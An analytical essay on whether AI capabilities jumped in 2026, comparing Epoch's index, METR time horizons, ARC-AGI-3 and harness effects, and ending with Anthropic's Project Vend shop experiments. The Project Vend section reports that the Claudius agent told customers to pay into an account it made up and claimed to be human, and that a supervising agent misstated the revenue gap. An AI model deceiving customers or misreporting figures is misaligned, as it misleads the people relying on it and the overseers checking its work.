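If AI crossed a threshold in 2026 that the continuous view can't explain, the leading models' scores should have risen well above the earlier trend. On the longest-running measures, progress sped up in 2024, before any of the autumn's agent platforms existed, and has kept roughly the same pace since, so these measures show no such rise. Results on a newer test, ARC-AGI-3, look very different and are the best evidence for a jump.

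### A jump, a steeper slope or no change

Suppose the best score on some measure has been rising by 8 points a year. It might continue at that rate, jump by 5 points at once and then go back to rising by 8 a year, or start rising by 15 a year without a jump. The jump and the faster rise lead to the same score after about nine months, so you can't tell which happened from two readings that far apart. After two years the difference is clear, because the total gain is 21 points with the jump and 30 with the faster rise.

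AI Impacts, a research group, worked out a way to measure jumps in any technology. In AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated in 2020, the size of a jump is the number of years by which a result came early:

D = (y₂ − y₁)/r − (t₂ − t₁)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the old and new results, t₁ and t₂ are their dates, and r is the earlier rate of progress per year. In the group's example, a technology stands at 600 units and improves by 2 units a year. Five years later an invention takes it to 800. At the earlier rate that gain would have taken 100 years, so it came 95 years early.

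*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a study by AI Impacts, measures jumps by how many years ahead of the earlier trend they came. Of the 38 trends studied, 20 had a jump of at least ten years, and 15 had one of at least 100 years, which the study calls large. In 12 trends, a large jump was also robust, meaning the researchers judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new result to be a definite departure from it. The study traces all the large, robust jumps to ten events. Nuclear weapons came about 7,000 years early in energy released per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable about 2,000 years early in message speed. The researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so 12 in 38 is more like an upper limit than a typical rate.

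Neither of the two case studies about AI contained a jump of ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in image recognition when the neural network AlexNet appeared in 2012, but the researchers had only two earlier years to compare it with. Penicillin didn't produce a jump in the American death rate from syphilis either, so a technology can matter a great deal without producing one.

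Whether a measurement shows a jump also depends on which curve the researcher extends from earlier data. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships shows eleven moderate jumps between 1637 and 1876 if the expected growth is linear or exponential, but none if it is hyperbolic. Anyone who says that AI has jumped therefore has to specify the trend they are comparing it with.

Ten years is far too high a threshold for AI because leading models have improved so much in the past three years alone. The formula still works with months instead of years, as long as the result is also compared with the normal scatter around the trend.

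### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a standard test for AI models. Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. That means the best models all score near the top and the test can no longer tell them apart. Epoch gets round this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models from different years seldom take the same tests, but enough of the tests overlap to link them, much as an exam board can compare pupils who sat different papers. The index rests on one equation:

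expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Steady improvement in a model's capability can look like a jump on one benchmark and a gradual rise on another, because benchmarks differ in how steeply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* measures capability as an index score and this steepness as α, and compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with an α of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with an α of 0.08, it needs about 35.

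Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability scale has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

GPT-6 Astra, the model behind OpenAI's Dots, is a good test case. The best score on the index in April 2026 was about 162, from GPT-5.5 Pro. Astra came out 133 days later, and at the trend of 14 points a year, the best score should have risen about 5 points by then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Astra at 166, and another Epoch page put it at 167. Astra was therefore somewhere between three weeks behind the trend and five days ahead of it, which is not a jump. A different composite index, compiled by the company Artificial Analysis, showed no dramatic gain either. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Astra 4 points above OpenAI's previous model and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

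Epoch's index can miss a small jump. Epoch expected 90% of new records in early September to fall between 162.0 and 170.8, and the top of that range is almost five months of progress above the trend. A model would therefore have stood out if it arrived a year early, but not three months early.

The table applies AI Impacts' formula to other records on the index. It uses Epoch's older rate of 6 points a year for the first two models and 14 for the rest.

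| New record | Compared with | Expected gain | Actual gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 12 weeks earlier | 1.4 | 6.6 | about 10 months early |
| o1, December 2024 | o1-mini, 14 weeks earlier | 1.6 | 6.0 | about 9 months early |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | o3-pro, 8 weeks earlier | 2.2 | 2.5 | a week early |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 7 weeks earlier | 1.9 | 3.2 | a month early |
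| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 7 weeks earlier | 1.8 | 0.8 | a month late |

The only sizable jumps came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 family, the first reasoning (or "thinking") models. Even those are uncertain, because the error range on o1-mini's score allows for a jump of anywhere from three to 13 months.

### The change of pace in 2024

The steeper slope has much better support. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration in April 2024, and Epoch's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the rate at about 8 points a year before then and about 15 after. Epoch also found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, which it dated to October 2024.

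Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures. It fitted each curve to the early data only, checked how well the curve predicted the following months, then added another data point and repeated the process. This penalises curves that fit past data well but forecast badly. On three of the measures (the index, METR's horizons and a set of maths tests), the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line starts higher and is two to three times as steep.

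One of the eight curves Epoch tested was a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. It didn't fit best overall, but several curves that keep bending upwards did well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. A single change of pace in 2024 fits the data slightly better than continuing acceleration does, but the data don't rule out either.

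The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent training hasn't focused on those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, which may be too few to detect a change. Still, the three measures that accelerated rely heavily on maths and programming, where software can check an answer and companies can use the result to train models. The design studio's agent does work that is harder to check, so it may have improved more slowly than the index.

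Epoch attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, but something else may have started it. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, places the change in February or March 2024, half a year before the first reasoning model came out, and points out that several non-reasoning models already lie on the faster trend line. The 2026 agent platforms can't have caused the acceleration, because even the latest proposed date, October 2024, is well over a year before the first of them.

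Faster progress can look like a jump to anyone who stopped following the scores. If the old trend for ordinary models had continued, the best score in September 2026 would have been about 145. Astra scored about 21 points higher, a lead equal to more than three years of progress at the old rate, but nearly all of that lead built up in small steps.

### A moving scale

Scores have risen again since September, but Epoch changed how it calculates them on 4 November, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so a fair comparison needs a trend fitted to the new scores. Globaia, a website that charts the index, puts the current record at 174. Epoch's September trend line predicted 168 for mid-November, which makes the latest models look five months early. But Globaia now gives the original GPT-4 a score of 122, where Epoch had 126 in September, even though the model hasn't changed since 2023.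 The scale seems to have stretched on either side of its two fixed points, so comparing a new score with the old trend could show a jump that didn't happen.

There is also a more basic objection, which is that equal gains in index points may not be equal gains in capability. *General capability*, a forum post, compares index points to IQ points, whose spacing depends on the scale designers' assumptions. Going from an IQ of 115 to 130 needn't be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Epoch's own paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), says its researchers chose a single scale mainly for simplicity, and that methods for joining different benchmarks remain largely untested.

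Converting points into months removes part of the problem. If Epoch doubled every score, the yearly rate would also double and D would stay the same. But stretching only the top of the scale would make recent models seem to come early, and compressing it could hide a real jump. METR's time horizons avoid this difficulty because they are measured in hours of skilled human work.

### METR's time horizons

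METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's success rates against the logarithm of task length and reads the model's time horizon off that curve. METR's January 2026 figures give a doubling time of about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* compares an original doubling time of seven months with a newer one of three and a half months. The slower rate multiplies the horizon by about three in a year, and the faster one by about 11. One caveat in the post is that METR's tasks are mostly coding, on which the AI companies concentrate, but the post also cites a speedup in Epoch's broader index at about the same time as partial reassurance.

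How early a result looks depends on which of those rates it is compared with. METR's January table put Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, at 320 minutes. Globaia gives roughly 17 hours for the best model in April 2026, which is 1.7 doublings in about five months. That is the increase expected at 89 days per doubling, but at seven months per doubling it would have taken nearly a year, which makes the result about seven months early.

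The measurements are imprecise. At the recent pace of one doubling every 89 days, an error range of a factor of two in each direction equals about three months of progress either way. In March 2026, METR also corrected its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a month of progress. A reader who compared an uncorrected figure with a corrected one could easily miss a small jump or see one that didn't happen.

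METR regards any time horizon above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, researchers need many tasks that it fails and many that it completes, but even METR's enlarged set has few that take a working day or longer. Once a model can do most of those, the 50% point lies beyond nearly all the data, so the estimate depends on a few results. A model with a true horizon of 100 hours might then get about the same estimate as one with a true horizon of 17 hours. At the recent pace, that gap is seven or eight months of progress, so METR could miss a jump of that size.

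The shape of the trend is also unclear. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four kinds of growth to METR's results and finds that they all describe the past equally well but give different forecasts. With steady exponential growth, the horizon would reach 125 years of human work between mid-2031 and late 2033. With growth that keeps accelerating, it could reach that length as early as July 2028.

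### From 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The test puts an agent into small games it has never seen, without instructions, and the agent has to find out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. The best AI model scored 0.5% at the launch, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. All three results come from the foundation's standard harness. (OpenAI prefers a figure of 99.9%, which noze's *GPT-6 Astra* contrasts with the lower one and which Astra achieved in a different harness.)

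AI Impacts' formula can't measure a jump on a new test, because it divides by the earlier rate of progress and a new test has none. Running older models on the test wouldn't help much, because most would score close to zero, and those scores wouldn't show whether models were getting nearer to success.

The equation behind Epoch's index implies that steady progress makes a straight line in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the score, rather than in percentages. In log-odds, the three ARC-AGI-3 results are −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. The pace hardly changed on this scale, with a rise of about 1.1 a month between March and July and about 1.0 a month between July and September. In percentage points, it more than tripled, from about 7 a month to 24. Three results from two companies are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that the percentages alone don't prove that progress on the test is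 accelerating.

This doesn't explain why the scores rose so fast. Claude Opus 4.6, which scored the 0.5%, stands at 155 on Epoch's index, 11 points below Astra. On a test as steep as the original ARC-AGI, 11 points would have raised the score from 0.5% to about 5%. For the same 11 points to raise it to 62.7%, ARC-AGI-3 would have to be about two and a half times as steep. That is possible, because a small weakness lowers the score a lot when a game requires several discoveries in a row, as it does on any all-or-nothing test. Or models may have improved far more at working out unfamiliar rules than they have in general. That would be a candidate for a jump, and an important one, because a new employee spends much of the first month working out unfamiliar rules.

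Companies may also have trained for this kind of game once the test became well known. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, making their models look more capable than they are. A second test of the same skill, written by other people and kept secret until after a model's release, would help to separate practice from ability. Scores on related work would help too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer through the screen, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model. Astra also took 40 minutes per task instead of 75. That is good progress in two months, but far smaller than the change on ARC-AGI-3, and using a computer is closer than playing these games to what the studio's agent does.

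### Two models above the cyber trend

In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two models had exceeded the trend in its tests of autonomous hacking. This is in one respect stronger evidence of a jump than ARC-AGI-3, because AISI had an earlier trend to use as a baseline.

However, two results above the trend line could mean either a jump or the start of a steeper slope. After a jump, later models would improve at the old rate from the new, higher level, while on a steeper slope their scores would rise further and further above the old line. Training aimed at hacking could also raise these scores without much effect on office work.

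A model's training data may include descriptions of the weaknesses that a cyber test asks it to find. noze reports that Astra's score on one cyber benchmark fell from 100% to 39% when the test was rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. This doesn't show that AISI's tasks have the same flaw, but it is a reason to want new tasks before treating a very high cyber score as a new ability.

### How much saturated tests can hide

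Broad measures up to September 2026 suggest that capabilities began improving faster in 2024, with a jump equal to perhaps several months of progress when reasoning models arrived. The measures make a general jump of a year or more since then unlikely. They can't rule out a jump of a few months, and such jumps are becoming harder to detect as models reach the top scores on the tests.

*A benchmark is a sensor* estimates the loss of precision with a simple model, using the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level maths problems. A score of 50% there fixes a model's place on Epoch's index to within about 0.75 points, or three weeks of progress. A score of 95% fixes it only to within about 4 points, or three and a half months. The exact numbers warrant great caution, according to the post, but the reasoning behind them is sound. When a model gets nearly everything right,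 a few flawed questions can affect its score as much as a real improvement does.

Combining many tests delays the problem without solving it. Epoch includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. As models improve, they score above 90% on more of the older tests, and the ranking of the best models comes to depend on a handful of new, hard ones. These new tests also have the least evidence about how steep they are.

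A very large leap would still be easy to see, because the new model would lead in every subject at once. Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's separate index for maths in September, but its software engineering score was 164, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

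## How much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the harness

A company that launches an agent platform often changes the model and the harness at the same time, and a single score can't show which change helped. Researchers can separate the two by running the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses, on the same tasks. In experiments that hold the model fixed, switching the harness has changed one model's score by almost nothing and another's by nearly 50 percentage points.

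### Four scores instead of two

Suppose the design studio tests its old and new agents on 100 overdue invoices and counts how many each combination of model and harness collects. The numbers are invented.

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 55 |
| New model | 60 | 85 |

The new model collects 20 more invoices than the old one in the old harness and 30 more in the new harness, an average gain of 25. The new harness adds 15 invoices with the old model and 25 with the new one, an average of 20. The harness therefore adds 10 more invoices with the new model than with the old one, a difference statisticians call an interaction. This could happen if the new harness can search years of email but only the new model can interpret the results.

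When a launch replaces both the model and the harness, readers see only the rise from 40 to 85. Even someone who has all four scores can divide those 45 points in different ways. If the studio installs the harness first, the harness seems to contribute 15 points and the model 30. If it installs the model first, the model seems to contribute 20 and the harness 25. Averaging the two results gives the model 25 points and the harness 20. Splitting the 10 points that appear only when both are installed equally in this way is reasonable, but it is only a convention.

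All four combinations also need the same tasks, the same budget and working tools. Agents often succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so a fair test needs many tasks or repeated runs.

### Small differences in programming

METR runs most of its time-horizon tests in two plain harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct, the simpler one, carries out an action, shows the model the result and repeats. Triframe gets several proposals for each action, has the model rate them and carries out only the best. Critics suspected that commercial harnesses would do much better, and in February 2026 METR checked this with Claude Code and Codex, the programming harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models.

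To allow for chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was longer with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost a tie. GPT-5's was longer with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%, so Codex was probably a little worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

METR also checked whether its test handicapped the products. It gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code four times as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), and the horizon barely changed. Its scoring software had rejected some correct answers over stray spaces and line breaks, so METR rescored them. The products were still handicapped because they are meant for use with a person. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering more help, but there was no user to reply. The test therefore can't show how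 much Codex helps a programmer who answers. METR's error bars are also wide enough that the test could have missed a moderate improvement.

In September, the Chinese company DeepSeek ran a broader test of one model, using eight configurations of six harnesses (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, 2026). The model scored between 65.5% and 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, and between 84.1% and 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work through a computer's command line. DeepSeek's previous Flash model scored 54.4% and 82.7%, respectively. On DeepSWE, the new model beat its predecessor's score by at least 11 points in every harness. On Terminal-Bench, the new model's scores varied by 6.5 points between harnesses, almost as much as the 7.9-point gap between the two models' reported scores.

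More elaborate harnesses didn't do better. The top score on each test came from a harness that offered a single tool, the command line, and DeepSeek's own harness did worse with 26 tools than with one. Four versions of Claude Code scored within 1.4 points of each other. DeepSeek suggests that the model can work with unfamiliar harnesses because its training included many kinds of tools and environments. That may well be right, but if so, a model trained for one harness might be less adaptable. DeepSeek also has a commercial interest in this result, because it wants customers to use its model everywhere.

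*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. Differences between tasks accounted for 32% of the variation in success, differences between models for 2.7% and differences between harnesses for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation from run to run. The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

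However, every combination solved at least 84% of the tasks, so changing the model or the harness could make only a small difference to the score. Even so, Inkling's rise from 84.1% to 91.6% nearly halved its failures.

These results count against a strong version of the interface reading, at least in programming. If an elaborate harness adds little to a simple one, a redesigned harness is unlikely to explain a large gain. But each experiment compared working harnesses with one another, and none included a chatbot without tools, which would have failed almost every task. The experiments therefore don't measure the gain from moving from a chatbot to an agent, as OpenClaw's users did.

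### Large gaps on other tests

GAIA is a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the independent researcher Starace (2026) tested five models on these questions in three harnesses. On the harder of the two difficulty levels he used, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of questions correctly in a ReAct harness and 84% in one that divides the work between a planner, a worker and a checker.

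That 28-point gap probably has little to do with the division of labour. The ReAct harness operated a web browser, while the other had a search tool and a text editor. Starace's third harness had the same tools as the second but no checker, and Opus scored 82% in it, so with the tools held constant, the harness design changed Opus's score by about one point. The 84% also excludes runs that a technical fault cut short, and counting those as wrong reduces the 28-point gap to 14.

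The checker made a much bigger difference for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. With the same tools, Haiku scored 51% with a checker and 25% without, which may be because a weaker model makes more mistakes for a checker to catch. Starace concluded that Anthropic's more capable models were no less sensitive to the harness on the harder questions, but that conclusion depends on a comparison in which the tools also changed. With the tools held constant, the gap between scores with and without the checker shrinks from 26 points for Haiku to 3.5 for the mid-range Sonnet 4.6 and about one for Opus. This pattern may not hold for other companies' models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 11 points higher without the checker than with it.

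Even larger gaps appear on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public collection of tests that runs models in more than one harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites its results on a small set of programming tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-Agent, a harness built for programming, but 34% in a general-purpose harness. GPT-5 solved 46% in SWE-Agent and 12% in the general-purpose harness, and for OpenAI's older o4-mini the gap was nearly 48 percentage points.

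They argue that when leading models of similar ability work on long tasks, the harness often matters more than the model. On an earlier version of SWE-Bench Pro, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in the same harness, while Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in that harness.

This argument depends heavily on the restriction to models of similar ability. The choice of model will matter little when the models compared are closely matched, but a launch usually replaces a model with a better one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues say that a full grid of comparable models and harnesses would count against them if results varied more between models than between harnesses. Dan and colleagues found that result a few months later. In their grid, the model accounted for about nine times as much of the variation as the harness, although nearly all the tasks were solved.

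### ARC-AGI-3's two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3's games require an agent to discover unfamiliar rules over many moves, so what the agent can remember matters a great deal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. If a model works out that a lever opens a door only when a light is on, that reasoning remains available in the Provider Adapter, but in the Standard harness the model must put it in its notes or work it out again later.

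ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, at a cost of $19,000. Extra thinking doesn't explain the difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Where Astra succeeded in both, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter.

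News coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW, which made the same comparison itself, points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. As with the launch in the studio example, the model and the harness changed together, and the coverage quoted only two of the four scores.

OpenAI published something close to the missing fourth score in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's scores tripled when OpenAI turned on one setting that retained the model's reasoning and another that condensed long conversations. If the 7.8% also tripled, Sol would score about 23%.

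| | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 23% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

On these figures, the new model adds 55 points in the Standard harness and about 77 in the other, an average of 66. The harness adds about 16 points to Sol and 37 to Astra, an average of 26. The model would account for roughly 70% of the 92-point rise. This estimate is rough because OpenAI may have used different games and a different harness from ARC Prize. But the 55-point gain doesn't depend on the estimate, and a new interface can't explain it because both models used the Standard harness.

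Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in that harness, compared with a published score of 30.16%. If the result holds up, a model released before Astra would match Astra's best result, which would be the strongest evidence yet for the interface reading. However, this is a company's figure for its own product, and people who have played the games can build what they learned into a harness, even without meaning to. The result would be much more convincing if ARC Prize repeated it on games that the harness's designers had never seen.

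### Why the results conflict

The gaps below are all between harnesses running the same model. The last column gives the most likely main reason for each.

| Test | Model | Gap in points | Likely main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | GLM-5.3 | 0.9 | Chance |
| DeepSWE | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.7 | Number and design of the tools |
| GAIA, harder level | Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 to 28 | Different tools |
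| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 37 | Whether the harness keeps earlier reasoning |
| HAL, programming | o4-mini | nearly 48 | A specialised harness against a general one |

A harness matters more in tasks where an agent can't easily recover what it forgets. A programming agent that loses track can reread the code and rerun the tests, so a command line makes up for a lot of what a simple harness lacks. In a game with hidden rules, an agent that loses its reasoning has to rediscover the rules. Office work combines both situations. The studio's accounting software always shows which invoices are overdue, but an agent might have learned from a long email exchange that one client pays only after a phone call. The autumn's platforms store that kind of knowledge between sessions, so their harnesses could add more to office work than Claude Code added on METR's tasks.

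A harness can also be tailored to one kind of work. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to study records of an agent's successes and failures and rewrite its harness accordingly. The paper reports that the resulting harnesses beat ones designed by people in all four fields tested. In one example, programming agents could already write the correction but saved their changes too early, so the final submission came out empty. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by over 2%.

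In extreme cases, the harness can do the job without a model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a test in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable online service. The harness fetched every page, retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no model scored 96.8. The scoring was also faulty, because invented records earned the same mark as correct ones.

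The researchers then left those decisions to the models and compared the submitted records with the true ones. Eight models that had been almost indistinguishable now scored from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Both changes were necessary. With correct scoring alone, every model still got the same mark as long as the harness made the decisions. The harness could also be making the decisions in an impressive demonstration of a business agent, and a buyer who discovered this might save money by using the script without the model.

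A token limit can create a gap between harnesses where none would otherwise exist. When Dan and colleagues set no limit, Kimi K3 solved nearly all the tasks in both harnesses, but it used 2.6 million tokens per task in one and 1.3 million in the other. With a limit of 2 million, it would often have run out in the first harness but not in the second.

Broken tools are harder to spot, because a faulty installation lowers the score just as a bad design would. Two of the harnesses that Dan and colleagues used wouldn't install on some test systems until the researchers repaired them. Even then, the team lost 13 runs to a mismatch between software versions.

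Finally, comparing the best harness with the worst exaggerates the difference between them. If eight harnesses were equally good and each score had a standard error of one point, the highest and lowest scores would still differ by nearly three points on average. Chance could therefore explain GLM-5.3's gap and part of DeepSeek's, but not Sonnet's 34-point gap on HAL, which has a standard error of about 9 points even with only 50 tasks.

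### Ranking systems and ranking models

Choosing between complete agents, each a particular model in a particular harness, requires different evidence from deciding which company has the better model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks in October to see how far they support each kind of ranking. It measured reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the ranking would stay the same under different test conditions. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete agents and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models.

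Adding more tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1. With an unlimited number of tasks, reliability reaches a ceiling:

ceiling = V_model/(V_model + V_int/n)

Here V_model is the variance between models, V_int measures how much the models' relative advantages change from one harness to another, and n is the number of harnesses. If V_model and V_int are equal, the ceiling is 0.67 with two harnesses and 0.91 with ten. A researcher with money to spare should therefore add harnesses before adding tasks.

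A low reliability doesn't mean that harnesses matter more than models, because the formula counts a harness's effect only where it differs between models, as when a harness helps Haiku and holds Gemini back. If a new harness raised every model's score by 20 points, neither the ranking of the models nor the reliability would change. The estimates are also uncertain, because each of the nine HAL benchmarks in the study used only two or three harnesses.

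This limits what anyone can conclude from a ranking of agents. If OpenAI's Dots did better than Claude Duet on office tasks, the studio's owner would have a good reason to choose Dots for similar work, but a much weaker reason to think that OpenAI had the better model.

### What a harness gain is worth

Defenders of the threshold claim can rightly reply that buyers use the whole system, so a gain from the harness is a real gain in what buyers can do. If the studio's agent collects 85 invoices instead of 40, the owner gets her money whether the model or the harness improved.

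The studio example shows how two ordinary improvements can combine to cross an adoption threshold. For a job where each botched attempt costs $400, agents need the 81% success rate worked out earlier. The new harness alone reaches 55% and the new model alone 60%. Adding their separate gains of 15 and 20 points would give 75%, but the interaction between them adds another 10 points, bringing the success rate to 85%. The owner could then truthfully say that agents had become profitable, although neither the new model nor the new harness would have been enough alone.

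The source of the gain matters more for predictions and for claims about AI in general. Competitors can copy a good harness, and customers can sometimes put an older or cheaper model in it, so the advantage may spread quickly. Some harness gains also happen only once. For example, a company that has stopped throwing away its model's reasoning can't get the same improvement again next year. A forecast that treats such a gain as part of a steady trend in models will be too high unless designers keep finding other improvements of the same size.

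The boundary between model and harness is also moving. In their survey of the field, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue that performance should be attributed to the model and harness together. They say developers increasingly train models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, functions that used to come mainly from the harness. An improvement first made in the harness can therefore later be trained into a new model.

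This makes the four-score experiment harder to interpret. An old model may do badly in a new harness because it lacks the ability, or because it was never trained to use the harness's tools. A harness that neither model was trained to use would give a fairer comparison.

None of these experiments tested the autumn's business agents. OpenAI could run Dots on GPT-5.6 Sol and publish the results next to Astra's. Google's customers could do part of the experiment themselves, since Google's workplace agent can run on more than one model. If an older model did nearly as well in that agent on a firm's own work, the interface reading would be right about that product. On DeepSWE and ARC-AGI-3, the newer models did so much better than their predecessors that the harness probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

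## Whether agents can run business operations unaided

The design studio's agent can correct an invoice once it finds the client's question about the purchase order number. To run the studio's accounts for a quarter, it would also have to notice problems nobody had pointed out, keep track of money for months and turn down bad deals. Since 2025, a few companies have tested agents on this kind of work by giving them a shop and some money. The agents have improved a lot, but people still played a large part in running each of the real shops described below.

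### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and used Slack to deal with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. Its instructions were to make a profit, and they stated that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic's report, *Project Vend*, prints those instructions but leaves the starting balance blank.

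The shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. Tungsten cubes had become a joke among the staff, and the agent quoted prices for them without finding out what they cost. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When an employee questioned the staff discount because nearly every customer was staff, the agent announced a plan to drop its discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. At the end of March it began to claim that it was human and promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

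Andon Labs' employees restocked the shop. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent, whose email tool could not reach anyone outside the experiment. So even if the shop had made a profit, that would not have shown whether the agent could deal with real suppliers.

The second phase went much better, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December. The shop now rarely had a week with a loss and had opened branches in New York and London, though it still couldn't reliably make a profit on its most popular products. Anthropic had moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and had added a customer database, a web browser and a record of what each item had cost. One of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them.

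The model and the harness both changed, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Anthropic also admits that its employees, who were the customers, had begun to tire of pestering the agent for discounts, which would have helped profits with any model.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent titled chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and understated the remaining gap by $63.55, giving it as $12,287.25. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite its chief executive. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which is a warning to firms that hope to replace a human supervisor with another agent.

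People prevented some of the worst mistakes. The two agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Claudius also could not pay suppliers itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to check every purchase. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support".

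To test the agents on customers it didn't control, Anthropic gave a machine to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The agent running it started with $1,000 and went broke by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism. The journalists were trying to trick it, and most shops have far fewer customers like that, but one is enough to ruin a business that anyone can talk out of its money.

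### A simulated year

In a simulation, researchers can test an agent without the human helpers and repeat the experiment. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year and has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money in its account at the end, averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

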